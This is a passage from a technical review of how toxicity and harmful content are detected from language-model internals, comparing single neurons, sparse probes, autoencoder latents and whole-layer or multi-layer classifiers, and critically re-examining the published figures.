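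The scores are probably high because many toxic comments contain a swear word or a slur. With maximum pooling, one such word is enough to produce a high value for the whole comment if the neuron responds strongly to it. If so, the same neuron would be worse at detecting abuse in polite language. Suau and colleagues do not report what their best neurons respond to.

### The comparison by Shaik and colleagues

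Shaik and colleagues tested whether individual neurons reliably indicate toxicity, and whether whole layers capture it more robustly. For English, they used Jigsaw and four models: BERT, BART, Llama-3.1 and Ministral. BERT is an encoder, which processes a whole text at once in both directions. Llama-3.1 and Ministral are decoders, which process text from left to right, and BART has both parts. For Chinese, they used ToxiCN with Chinese versions of BERT, BART and Llama, plus GLM-4.

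They scored neurons with the procedure above. For layers, they sorted the vectors of all the texts into two clusters with k-means and calculated the AUROC of cluster membership against the toxicity labels. The whole-layer analysis took just under two minutes per experiment, compared with about an hour for the neurons.

| Dataset and model | Neurons (AUROC, %) | Layers (AUROC, %) | Gain in points |
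|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw: BERT | 54.37 | 63.42 | 9.05 |
| Jigsaw: BART | 53.95 | 63.37 | 9.42 |
| Jigsaw: Llama-3.1 | 54.99 | 63.22 | 8.23 |
| Jigsaw: Ministral | 55.32 | 63.28 | 7.96 |
| **Jigsaw: mean** | **54.66** | **63.32** | **8.66** |
| ToxiCN: Chinese BERT | 55.71 | 60.42 | 4.71 |
| ToxiCN: Chinese BART | 56.07 | 59.41 | 3.34 |
| ToxiCN: Chinese Llama | 58.21 | 62.14 | 3.93 |
| ToxiCN: GLM-4 | 57.56 | 61.92 | 4.36 |
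| **ToxiCN: mean** | **56.89** | **60.97** | **4.08** |

Layers score higher than neurons in all eight rows. In their text, Shaik and colleagues report average gains of 15.84 percentage points for Jigsaw and 7.17 for ToxiCN, but these are relative gains, calculated by dividing the difference by the neurons' score. The absolute gains are 8.66 and 4.08 points. Relative gains are hard to interpret for AUROC because chance performance is 50, not 0. The layers' advantage on Jigsaw looks larger when measured from chance, since they score 13.3 points above it and the neurons 4.7.

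The text overstates the gain in average precision in the same way. It reports a gain of about 7.3 points on Jigsaw, but the scores rise by about 4 points, from 54.49 to 58.45. On ToxiCN it reports double-digit improvements in both F1 and average precision, but average precision rises by only 1.4 points and falls slightly for Chinese Llama.

F1 improves by about 21 points on Jigsaw, from 42.36 to 63.32. However, F1 depends on the threshold, and the paper does not report how it was set for each neuron. If a neuron's scores follow normal distributions, an AUROC of 54.66% should correspond to an F1 of about 53% on balanced data, with the threshold halfway between the class means. About half of the improvement may therefore come from poorly placed thresholds for the single neurons.

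The best layers tend to lie about 70–90% of the way through the encoders and 60–80% of the way through the decoders. Shaik and colleagues do not say whether the layer scores in their main table come from each model's best layer or are averages over several layers. The detection results are the same in their September 2025 preprint and the final conference paper.

### Which neurons the average includes

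The neuron score for each model appears to be an average, but the paper does not specify which neurons it covers. A separate table, which gives the share of each model's neurons with an AUROC above 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.55, rules out an average over all of them.

The 54.37% that Shaik and colleagues report for BERT cannot be an average over all its neurons. In BERT, 11.13% of neurons score above 0.50 and 3.68% score above 0.55. Even if every neuron had the highest score these shares allow (0.50 for those at or below 0.50, 0.55 for those between the two thresholds, and 1.00 for the rest), the average would be 52.1%. The same calculation rules out an average over all neurons in the other three models, although only narrowly for Ministral.

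| Model | Neurons above 0.50 | Neurons above 0.55 | Highest possible average over all neurons | Reported neuron score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.13% | 3.68% | 52.1% | 54.37% |
| BART | 19.91% | 5.85% | 53.3% | 53.95% |
| Llama-3.1 | 18.64% | 7.08% | 53.9% | 54.99% |
| Ministral | 22.97% | 9.46% | 55.2% | 55.32% |

The reported scores are consistent with an average over only the neurons above 0.50, which Suau and colleagues call experts. The neurons above 0.55 would then have to average between 0.59 and 0.60 in all four models, which is quite plausible. This inference assumes that both tables describe the same neurons and texts.

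The experiment appears to compare whole layers with the average expert neuron. Shaik and colleagues argue convincingly that 0.50 is far too low a threshold for calling a neuron an expert. Between 59% and 71% of the neurons that pass it, depending on the model, score no higher than 0.55. These low scores also explain why the average is so low, and the average is a poor guide to the best neurons, which are the ones someone would choose from when building a single-neuron detector.

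Shaik and colleagues do not report the score of the best neuron in any of their models. The best neurons in Suau and colleagues' models score 0.85 to 0.90, far above the 63% that whole layers reach. The figures are not directly comparable, because the models differ, the samples from Jigsaw differ, and Suau and colleagues scored their neurons on the same sentences they had used to find them. But whole layers would come out ahead only if these differences accounted for more than 20 points.

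An average expert neuron's AUROC of 0.5466 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.17, while the top neurons' AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.90 correspond to about 1.5 and 1.8. If all the scores were normally distributed, the formulas for adding up weak signals imply that it would take about 80 to 120 independent neurons of average strength to match one of the best neurons. If the average neurons' errors had a correlation of just 0.01, no number of them would reach an AUROC of 0.90.

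The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that a neuron with an AUROC just above 0.5 is nearly useless on its own. It also suggests that layers have an advantage when labelled data is very scarce, because finding a good neuron requires labels for many sentences, while k-means needs labels only to identify which of the two clusters is toxic.

Shaik and colleagues go further and describe neurons as unstable indicators. Showing this would require scoring the same neurons on two sets of texts and finding that their ranking changed. *ExpertLens* offers some evidence against instability. It applies the expert-neuron method to concepts such as "cat" and reports that the resulting representations are stable across models and datasets and closely match human representations inferred from behaviour. It is an open question whether the same holds for toxicity, which is much harder to define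 than a concept like "cat".

### AUROC when the detector gives only yes or no

The score for layers also has limitations, some of which put the layers at a disadvantage. For example, k-means only assigns each comment to one of two clusters, while the neurons have graded scores.

With hard labels, AUROC reduces to a simple average. Let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of toxic texts in the cluster that counts as toxic, and let TNR be the true negative rate, the share of non-toxic texts in the other cluster. Now pick one toxic and one non-toxic text at random:

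- The detector ranks them correctly if both are in the right cluster, which has a probability of TPR × TNR.
- They tie if they are in the same cluster, which has a probability of TPR × (1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR) × TNR. A tie counts as half.

Adding the first probability to half of the second gives:

AUROC = (TPR + TNR) / 2

The layer results fit this formula. In every row of the paper's table, the layers' AUROC equals their recall to two decimal places, as expected if the reported recall is averaged over the two classes.

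We can estimate how much the hard labels lowered the layers' AUROC. Suppose the clusters reflect a graded score that is normally distributed in each class, and k-means splits it halfway between the class means. A TPR and a TNR of 63.3% then correspond to a d′ of about 0.68, which gives an AUROC of about 68.5% for the graded score. Shaik and colleagues could have computed such a score from the same clusters by subtracting each text's distance to one centre from its distance to the other, and this would probably have raised the layers' AUROC by about five points.

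The choice of which cluster counts as toxic may also have favoured the layers. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so the researchers have to make this choice themselves. If they choose whichever cluster gives the higher score, a layer can never score below 50%. The procedure makes no such adjustment for neurons, and it discards any neuron whose values drop on toxic text, however reliably they drop. Between 77% and 89% of the neurons in the four English models score at or below 0.50, and some of them may be good detectors if low values are taken as the sign of toxic text.

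The biggest disadvantage for layers is that k-means ignores the labels, so a score of 63% does not measure how much information about toxicity the layer contains. Probes trained on labelled texts, which the next section covers, score much higher.

Shaik and colleagues also report a silhouette score for each layer, which measures how cleanly the two clusters separate by comparing each text's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other. The score runs from −1 to 1, and it can be high even if the clusters do not match the split between toxic and non-toxic text. They describe a strong correlation between this score and AUROC across models, but their main table does not show one. On Jigsaw, Llama-3.1 has a silhouette score of 0.41 and BERT has 0.25, yet BERT has the slightly higher AUROC. The correlation is about −0.4 across the four Jigsaw models and −0.1 across the four ToxiCN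 models, although four points are too few to establish a trend.

### Did the length of the comments affect the results?

If the neurons had nothing to do with toxicity, about half of them should score above 0.50 by chance, but in BERT only 11% do. Random classifiers, to which Shaik and colleagues compare the neurons, would not fall on the same side of 0.50 so consistently. Something seems to be lowering most neurons' scores.

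The toxic comments may be shorter, which would have this effect because the maximum of many values tends to be higher than the maximum of a few. Shaik and colleagues do not report the comments' lengths, and the scores cannot confirm a difference.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a neuron ignores toxicity, and its value at each token is an independent draw from the same distribution. Take a toxic comment of 50 tokens and a non-toxic one of 100. The highest of the 150 values is equally likely to be at any token, so it falls in the toxic comment with a probability of 50/150. The neuron's AUROC would be 0.33, even though it has no information about toxicity. In general:

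AUROC = n / (n + m)

Here n and m are the numbers of tokens in the toxic and non-toxic comments. With n = 80 and m = 100, the AUROC would be 0.44. Neighbouring tokens in real text often produce similar values, so the effect would be smaller in practice, but even a small shift could put most of the neurons below 0.50.

If this happened, the experiment understated how well neurons detect toxicity. A neuron that responds to insults would have scored above 0.50 only if that response outweighed the effect of length. Some neurons with a low AUROC would also be responding only to length, so they would not be useful detectors in reverse.

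Suau and colleagues also take the maximum over tokens, so sentence length could have affected their results. It probably did not inflate the scores of their best neurons. If the toxic sentences had been longer, most neurons would probably have scored above 0.50, but Suau and colleagues report that most are not experts.

### Did every model find the same split?

BERT, BART, Llama-3.1 and Ministral differ in size, design and training data, but their layer scores on Jigsaw all fall between 63.22% and 63.42%. Another plot in the paper adds GPT-2, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa, and every model in it scores between 62.8% and 64.0%.

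The four models' scores are closer together than chance would normally produce if the models made unrelated mistakes. With 6,090 toxic comments and as many non-toxic ones, each score has a sampling error of about 0.4 points. The scores of four equally good models that erred on different comments would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, but the actual standard deviation is 0.09. The simplest explanation is that the clusters in all four models contain largely the same comments.

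The paper's other figures also indicate how k-means split the comments. On a balanced set of texts, precision and recall averaged over the two classes agree only if the two clusters are about the same size. They differ by at most 0.01 points in the four Jigsaw rows. Each model therefore seems to have divided the comments into two nearly equal halves, one about 63% toxic and the other about 37% toxic. (The texts must indeed have been balanced. On the full, unbalanced dataset, the same clusters would have an average precision over the two classes of about 55%.)

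The equal split of comments is consistent with k-means having cut a broad, continuous property near its middle. That property could be toxicity, but a good toxicity detector would not put 37% of the toxic comments in the wrong half. It could instead be something simpler that every model represents, such as a comment's formality or length.

Text length could affect a layer's vector even after averaging over tokens. Models often add a special marker at the start of a text, and this marker makes up a fifth of the average in a five-token text but only a hundredth in a hundred-token one. If the marker's activations are unusual, the vectors for short comments will differ systematically from those for long ones. Shaik and colleagues do not say how they reduced each layer's token activations to one vector per text, so it is hard to tell how strong this effect would be.

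Length alone could produce the result. If 63% of the toxic comments and 37% of the non-toxic ones were shorter than the median, a detector that called every short comment toxic would have an AUROC of 63%, the same as the layers. The same difference in length could also lower the neurons' scores, so it might explain both why neurons look bad and why layers look better.

All of this is inference from published figures, and nobody seems to have tested it. The argument is also weaker for ToxiCN, where the layer scores range from 59.41% to 62.14% and the clusters appear to be less equal in size. A quick check would be to rank the comments by length alone, without the language model, and compute the AUROC.

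Shaik and colleagues give two sizes for ToxiCN, 12,011 posts and 2,411, and the smaller may be a held-out test set. The sampling error of a layer's score would be about 0.5 points with 12,011 posts and about 1 point with 2,411. The average gain of 4.08 points is probably too large to be chance in either case, but they report no error bars for these results.

### What a fair comparison would need

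A fair comparison would need separate texts for selection and scoring, including when choosing the best layer. Shaik and colleagues do not describe such a split, and their procedures for neurons and layers each use a single set of texts. This matters little for an average over thousands of neurons or for clusters that k-means finds without labels, but much more for the best neuron out of a million or a probe with thousands of weights.

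Researchers should also pool tokens the same way for the neuron and the layer. Ideally they would report results for both the maximum and the mean, since the maximum may suit a neuron that responds to single words while the mean suits a probe. Both the neuron and the layer should produce graded scores, and a neuron whose values fall on toxic text should count as much as one whose values rise. Without training, researchers could run k-means with two clusters on a single neuron's values, as they would on a layer's. With training, they could fit a threshold and a direction to the neuron and a probe to its layer.

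Comparison with several simple detectors would help to interpret the scores. A detector based only on comment length would show how much of the result length can explain, as would repeating the experiment with toxic and non-toxic comments matched for length. A list of swear words would show whether the best neuron detects more than profanity. A probe on the ten or hundred best neurons would show how quickly adding more neurons stops helping.

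Jigsaw should be large enough to reveal an AUROC difference as small as 0.02 between the best neuron and a whole-layer probe. With half of the 6,090 toxic comments and an equal number of non-toxic ones set aside for testing, an AUROC near 0.87 would have a sampling error of about 0.005. The experiment would also need to be repeated on other datasets, because the best neuron for English insults on Wikipedia may not be the best one for threats or for Chinese text.

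## Classifiers trained on few units, one layer or many layers

Researchers can compare single neurons with whole layers by training probes on labelled texts. They can give a probe one unit, a few units, a whole layer or units from every layer, and measure how much each addition improves classification.

### How training sets the weights

Training adjusts a linear probe's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. For a toxic comment, the loss is about 0.1 if the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label "toxic", and about 2.3 if it assigns 0.1.

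Since a layer has thousands of units, researchers usually also penalize the weights themselves:

total loss = average cross-entropy + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

This is L1 regularisation, and λ sets its strength. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights instead. Both shrink the weights, but L1 sets many of them to exactly zero. As a weight gets close to zero, shrinking it further barely reduces the L2 penalty but still reduces the L1 penalty at the same rate.

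For example, suppose three units have best weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.05 without a penalty. In a simplified case where the units do not affect one another, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.9, 0.2 and 0. An L2 penalty of similar strength changes them to 0.91, 0.27 and 0.045, so all three units stay in the probe.

An informative unit can get a zero weight. If two units are exact copies, the L1 penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so training can drop one of them. The size of a weight also depends on the unit's usual range of values, unless the researchers first put all units on a common scale.

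### When one neuron is enough

An L1 penalty controls the number of units only indirectly. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) limits the number directly, using sparse probes that can use at most k neurons. A probe with k = 1 uses a single neuron, and raising k shows how much the extra neurons help.

Trying every combination of neurons is impractical, since a layer of 8,192 neurons has about 92 billion sets of three. Many methods therefore score each neuron separately, for example by how much its average activation differs between the two classes, and keep the top k. Gurnee and colleagues add two other methods. One trains a probe on a larger set of neurons, then repeatedly drops those with the smallest weights and retrains. The other, practical only for small k, finds the best set among the neurons that pass an initial filter.

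"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" covers a search for more than 100 features in seven open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Toxicity was not one of the features, but the results suggest when a single neuron might be enough. Single neurons were very good at detecting properties of a whole passage. For example, one neuron is active almost only on French text, and another almost only on code in the programming language Go.

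Even when one neuron is a near-perfect detector, the model may also hold the same information elsewhere. When the researchers set a French neuron to zero, prediction loss on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, perhaps because other units in the largest model carried much of the same information.

Compound words such as "social security" usually needed several neurons. On a wide collection of text, individual neurons in the early layers responded to "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases, although they seemed to detect it almost perfectly when the researchers compared it only with other phrases containing "social" or "security". Adding up the activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" almost completely from everything else, because the three rarely responded to the same unrelated phrase. Superposition predicts this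 kind of gain from combining neurons.

Another, simpler reason a few neurons can outperform one is that the label may cover several things. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, so a probe for athletes would need several of them even if each had a clear meaning. The same could be true of toxicity. Suppose a third of toxic comments are insults, a third are threats and a third are sexually explicit, and one neuron detects insults perfectly but ignores the rest. Its AUROC for toxicity would be only 0.67, because it would rank a third of the pairs of toxic and non-toxic comments correctly and tie on the others. A probe with one such neuron for each kind of toxic comment would reach 1.

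If separate neurons detect insults and threats, usually only one will be active on a given comment, whereas if toxicity is in superposition across several neurons, they should tend to be active together. Researchers could test these two explanations by checking how often the units that a toxicity probe selects are active on the same comments.

A neuron's score also depends on the choice of non-toxic examples. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score. Similarly, a neuron could look like a toxicity detector on Jigsaw if the comments contain few of the harmless texts that also activate it.

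### One learned feature against a whole layer

A concept that no single neuron captures may still correspond to a single learned feature. Sparse autoencoders, a widely used dictionary-learning method, learn such features, called latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on these latents than on the original activations.

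They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. For each task, they trained an L1 probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with classifiers trained on all the activations of the same layer, including a logistic probe with an L2 penalty.

The classifiers that used the whole layer did better on average. On almost every task, the latent-based probes scored higher as they used more latents, usually quite smoothly. The researchers also considered choosing between the two kinds of probe for each task by validation score. This method would have picked latent-based probes for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse overall than using only whole-layer probes.

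Small sets of latents had no average advantage even with very few training examples, where the earlier calculations suggest that few units should help most. One possible reason is that picking 16 latents out of 16,000 or more also takes data. In the calculation that favoured 100 informative units, we assumed that we already knew which ones they were.

The best single latent did extremely well on some tasks and poorly on others:

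| Task | AUROC of one latent |
|---|---|
| Does the text contain the phrase "living room"? | 0.999 |
| Is this place in Italy? | 0.989 |
| Is this news article fake? | 0.968 |
| Is this message spam? | 0.907 |
| Is this person an actor? | 0.830 |
| Is this question about belief states? | 0.638 |

A single latent is enough to identify a fixed phrase or a country, but not a category that depends on interpreting the text. Toxicity includes both kinds, since a slur is a particular word while a veiled threat depends on its context. The 113 tasks include a hate-speech dataset and ToxicChat, a set of conversations between users and chatbots, but Kantamneni and colleagues do not discuss single-latent results for either. Each latent is also computed from every unit in the layer, so these scores do not show that a single neuron would do as well.

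Some of the high scores had little to do with the task. One latent distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and human-written ones in a space. Another latent scored about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks because it tracked text length. Length is therefore a realistic alternative explanation for toxicity scores too, including those of Shaik and colleagues. Whole-layer probes can use the same shortcuts, and a logistic probe on the AI-text task also responded most strongly to punctuation.

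Token pooling affected the comparison considerably. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the latents beat the ordinary activations on 2.2% of tasks. When the researchers took each latent's maximum over all tokens but left the ordinary probes with the last token, this rose to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a learned weighting of the tokens:

score = a₁(x₁ · v) + a₂(x₂ · v) + … + a_T(x_T · v)

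Here x_t is the activation vector at token t, and v is the probe's weight vector. A second learned vector determines the token weights a_t, which add up to 1. When this probe was included in the comparison, the latents won on only 8.7% of tasks. Much of their apparent advantage had come from access to more of the text.

Using fewer units may help when the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found many errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences that annotators marked as grammatical or not. They trained three probes on the original labels, one using a single latent, one using 128 latents and one using the whole layer. They then tested the probes on sentences where a majority of three language models disagreed with the original labels. The single-latent probe agreed with the language models most often, and the whole-layer probe least often. A probe with thousands of weights may have learned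 some of the labelling errors. Over all the test sentences, however, the three probes were about equally accurate.

### A whole layer on Jigsaw

Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect toxicity from the final layer's whole residual stream, averaged over tokens. They used 90% of their Jigsaw comments for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy ranged from 91.0% to 96.1% across four models.

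These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the comments was toxic. The table gives estimates of what they would imply if the share were 9.5%, as in Shaik and colleagues' version of Jigsaw, or 50%. The estimates assume that the scores are normally distributed and that each probe uses the best possible threshold.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC if 9.5% are toxic | AUROC if half are toxic |
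|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 95.6% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 0.82 | 0.97 |

If 9.5% of the comments were toxic, Mistral's probe would be only half a percentage point more accurate than labeling every comment non-toxic, and it would catch about 13% of toxic comments. Its AUROC would still be well above chance, because a probe can rank comments reasonably well even if few pass its threshold. Gemma's probe would catch about 72% of toxic comments, so its accuracy would be impressive despite the imbalance.

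The balance of toxic and non-toxic comments also affects how the probes compare with single neurons. The best neuron that Suau and colleagues found in Mistral-7B had an AUROC of about 0.90. That neuron would outperform the whole-layer probe if 9.5% of the comments were toxic, but would do worse than the probe if half were. Reporting AUROC for the probe would have avoided most of this uncertainty.

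The differences between models are also odd. GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, beats Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion, by 3 points. Sampling error cannot explain this gap, since it is only about 0.1 points with about 56,000 test comments. It would be surprising if the smaller model represented toxicity better. The final layers of the larger models may have been harder to fit with a linear probe, or less suited to the task than their middle layers.

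Yang and colleagues also compared each probe's weight vector with the output vectors for words in the model's vocabulary. For three of the four models, the closest matches were mostly obscenities, while Llama's were a mix of obscenities and seemingly unrelated word fragments. This suggests that swear words contribute a lot to what the probes detect, though a probe can also use information that does not resemble any particular word.

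### Combining units from every layer

SIREN, the detector built by Jiao and colleagues, combines units from all layers. The researchers average activations over tokens, train an L1 probe on each layer, select the units with the largest weights and scale them by how well their layer's probe performed. They then train a neural network with two or three hidden layers on the scaled activations.

The number of units kept depends on a threshold η. The researchers divide the absolute value of each unit's weight by the layer's total to get the unit's share, then keep units from the largest share down until their combined share passes η. If six units have shares of 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, a threshold of 0.6 keeps two and a threshold of 0.9 keeps four.

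The layer weights mainly influence how the final network learns, because it could cancel almost any of them by using larger weights of its own. The exception is the weight of the worst layer, whose units the method multiplies by zero. Compared with treating all layers equally, the layer weights raised the average F1 by 1.3 points on both models that Jiao and colleagues tested.

The training data contained 236,528 examples from seven safety datasets, with about two-thirds coming from WildGuardMix and PKU-SafeRLHF. The labels distinguish harmful from safe content, so the results cover more than toxicity. On Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the best single layer had an average macro F1 of about 79, while the full system reached 86.7.

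Jiao and colleagues also varied the selection threshold on two smaller models. A threshold of 1 keeps all the units:

| Threshold η | F1 on Qwen3-0.6B | F1 on Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| 0.4 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| 0.6 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| 0.8 | 85.6 | 85.3 |
| 0.9 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| 1.0 | 84.9 | 85.7 |

On Llama-3.2-1B, a threshold of 0.6 keeps 571 of 32,706 units (1.75%), and a classifier trained on them reaches an F1 of 84.0. A threshold of 0.9 keeps 4,214 units and raises the F1 to 85.8, compared with 85.7 for all the units. Most units therefore add nothing measurable once the classifier has the best few thousand.

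This result does not show that a single unit is enough. The 571 units come from 16 layers, an average of about 36 per layer, and the final classifier can combine them in complicated ways. Jiao and colleagues do not report the score of the best single unit. At the lowest threshold, where they keep the fewest units, F1 on Llama falls by almost five points.

The 571 units are probably not neurons in the sense used here either. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, or 32,768 coordinates in all, which is almost exactly the total that Jiao and colleagues give. Its feed-forward blocks have four times as many neurons. If the units are residual-stream coordinates, a small number of them can still be a useful detector, but we can infer little from their number about how many neurons carry the signal. The near match would also mean that the L1 penalty set hardly any weights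 to exactly zero, so most of the sparsity comes from the threshold.

They report in their appendix that thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 keep about 10–50% of the units in each layer, much more than the 1.75–12.9% in the main text. The appendix percentages may describe other models, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat 1.75% as typical.

### How much do the extra layers add?

The full system scores about 8 points higher than the best single layer. The single-layer probes are linear, while the final classifier is a neural network that can learn curved boundaries and combinations of units. The gain could therefore come from the additional layers, the more flexible classifier or both. Training the same neural network on the best single layer, and a linear probe on the selected units from every layer, could separate the two effects.

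Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) ran something close to the first of these experiments in *Safety Beyond the Interface*. They trained a six-layer neural network on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using only the last token of each text. It reached an F1 of 83.5 on Aegis 2.0 and 82.7 on BeaverTails, compared with 82.9 and 83.8 for SIREN with the same language model. On average, a nonlinear classifier that used one layer of the language model did about as well as one that used all of them.

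This comparison is approximate. Khatri and colleagues appear to have trained a separate classifier for each dataset, which would let each adapt to that dataset's definition of harm, while SIREN learned all seven together. Their F1 matches the F1 for harmful texts alone, whereas SIREN's is the macro F1, and the test examples may differ between the two studies. Their lead author works for a company, Wrynx. Still, the result makes it quite plausible that much of SIREN's gain over a single layer comes from the classifier.

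Khatri and colleagues used a nonlinear classifier, so their experiment cannot establish their conclusion that safety information in the model is linearly separable. They report that the classifier has 12.6 million parameters, although the layers they list add up to about 13.9 million. A linear probe on the same layer would have 4,097. Their highest score, an F1 of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, covers only directly worded prompts because they excluded those with disguised intent.

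Adding language models helped even less than adding layers. Jiao and colleagues trained another network to combine SIREN's outputs from up to four models. The best combination used three models and scored 87.7, one point more than Qwen3-4B alone. Including the fourth lowered the score to 87.4. The detectors probably make many of the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same labels.

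The comparison with guard models has a separate problem. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the training portions of the same seven datasets they used to test it, but they used the guard models as released. SIREN could therefore learn how each dataset defines harmful content, while the guard models had to apply the definitions from their own training.

On Qwen3-4B, SIREN averages 86.7, which is 3.3 points higher than Qwen3Guard, a guard model built on the same base model. More than half of the gap comes from one dataset, OpenAI Moderation, where SIREN scores 91.2 and Qwen3Guard 78.3. Qwen3Guard does better on ToxicChat and WildGuard. Differences in how the datasets define harm could produce this pattern, but a uniform improvement in recognising harm would not.

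Jiao and colleagues also trained SIREN on the activations of the guard models themselves. This raised the score from 83.4 to 87.6 for Qwen3Guard-4B and from 77.0 to 87.1 for LlamaGuard3-8B, so the guard models' activations contained enough information to score much higher on these datasets. The improvement could come from reading more layers, training on the datasets, or both. The comparison would be fairer if the guard models were first fine-tuned on the same training data.

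### Which layers carry the signal

Studies disagree about where in a model toxicity is easiest to detect. Waldis and colleagues found the strongest signal in the lower layers, closest to the input. They studied more than 20 models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families, with over 100,000 probing runs. They trained linear probes to predict a toxicity score from 0 to 1 instead of a yes-or-no label, and measured success by the correlation between the predicted and actual scores.

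The researchers also test whether a model still carries information about the prompt's toxicity while it is writing. They report that models strongly encode the toxicity of both prompts and continuations, particularly in lower layers. They contrast this with *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, which located toxicity in the upper layers of GPT-2.

Other trained probes do best in the middle:

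| Study | What it measures | Strongest layers |
|---|---|---|
| Waldis and colleagues | How well a linear probe predicts toxicity scores | Lower layers |
| Jiao and colleagues | F1 of a linear probe for harmful content, on Qwen3-4B | Middle layers |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Average AUROC over many tasks | Layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Yang and colleagues | How far fine-tuning shifts activations along a toxicity direction | Upper layers |

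The clustering results of Shaik and colleagues suggest somewhat higher layers still, 60–80% of the way through decoders. Khatri and colleagues tested only the final layer, so their high scores are no evidence that it is the best one. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the best layer in Llama had only a slim advantage, which suggests that the exact choice of layer may not matter much.

The results from Yang and colleagues differ partly because they measure the size of a change rather than how well a layer separates two classes. They compared models before and after DPO, a fine-tuning method that trains a model to prefer one text over another. For each layer, they calculated how much fine-tuning changed the feed-forward block's output along the direction of their toxicity probe. The changes were negligible in roughly the first ten layers and grew over the later layers.

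A layer can show a larger difference between toxic and non-toxic texts yet separate them less well, because a detector's performance depends on the difference between the classes relative to the variation within them. Suppose the two classes differ by 0.2 along some direction in an early layer, and the standard deviation within each class is 0.1. Then d′ is 2 and the AUROC is 0.92. If the difference in a late layer is 2 but the standard deviation is 4, d′ is only 0.5 and the AUROC is 0.64. Values in the residual stream often grow with depth because every block adds to it, so raw differences tend to be larger in later layers even if those layers are no better for detection.

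Yang and colleagues also project every layer onto a direction learned from the final one. If an early layer represented toxicity in a perpendicular direction, its projection would be zero, even if a probe trained on that layer could separate the classes perfectly. Their method suits studying how fine-tuning affects the model's output, which depends directly on the final layer, but it cannot show where toxicity is easiest to detect.

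This does not explain why Waldis and colleagues favour lower layers than Jiao and colleagues, since both use linear probes and average over tokens. The reason may be their labels. An early layer's average mostly reflects which words appear in a text, which can be enough to predict profanity but not whether a sentence is a threat. For example, "You should kill that idea, not him." and "You should kill him, not that idea." contain the same words, so their token vectors have the same average before the first layer, and no probe on that average could tell them apart. The averages can differ after attention has moved information between the tokens.

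The token vectors before the first layer, taken in order, determine the text, so no later layer can contain more information about it. Later layers can, however, make some of that information easier for a linear probe to read from an average of the vectors. Jiao and colleagues' labels cover politely worded requests for dangerous instructions, which a list of words might not reveal, and this could favour the middle layers. Waldis and colleagues predict Perspective API scores, which may depend more on individual words. They find that sexually explicit toxicity depends on individual words, while threats depend on context.

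If this explanation is right, probes for profanity should perform best at earlier layers than probes for threats within the same model. Researchers could test this by training both kinds of probe on the same texts at every layer, with the same pooling and performance measure. If both performed best at the same layer, the disagreement would more likely come from differences between the models or in how each study measures performance.

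## Which units change what the model writes

A neuron can be good at detecting toxic text without making the model write any. Its activation depends on its input vector, while its effect on the next word depends on its output vector and on what later layers do with the result. AUROC is computed from the activation alone. Damping a neuron that responds to insults should make the model's writing less toxic if the neuron's output vector makes swear words more likely, but more toxic if it makes apologies more likely.

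A neuron can also make swear words more likely without distinguishing toxic text from other text. If it is equally active on every text, its AUROC is 0.5, but an output vector that points towards swear words still makes them slightly more likely in every text.

Researchers test which units affect a model's output by changing them and looking at what the model writes. Damping multiplies a unit's activation by a number below 1, and zeroing sets it to 0. Patching replaces the activation with a value from another version of the model. Steering adds or subtracts a fixed direction in the residual stream.

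Any of these changes can also damage the model, and a damaged model may write fewer insults only because it writes gibberish. Researchers therefore also measure perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

### A few toxic neurons or half of all neurons

DPO, the fine-tuning method mentioned earlier, uses this loss for each pair of a preferred and a rejected continuation:

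loss = −log σ(β(r₊ − r₋))

For the preferred continuation, r₊ is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the original model's. r₋ is the same quantity for the rejected continuation, and β is a constant. If the rejected continuations are toxic, the loss falls as the model makes them less likely relative to the preferred ones.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* attributed DPO's effect on GPT-2 Medium to a few toxic neurons, whose activations fall after training. Yang and colleagues, including that paper's lead author, Andrew Lee, tested this explanation on four models and found it incomplete.

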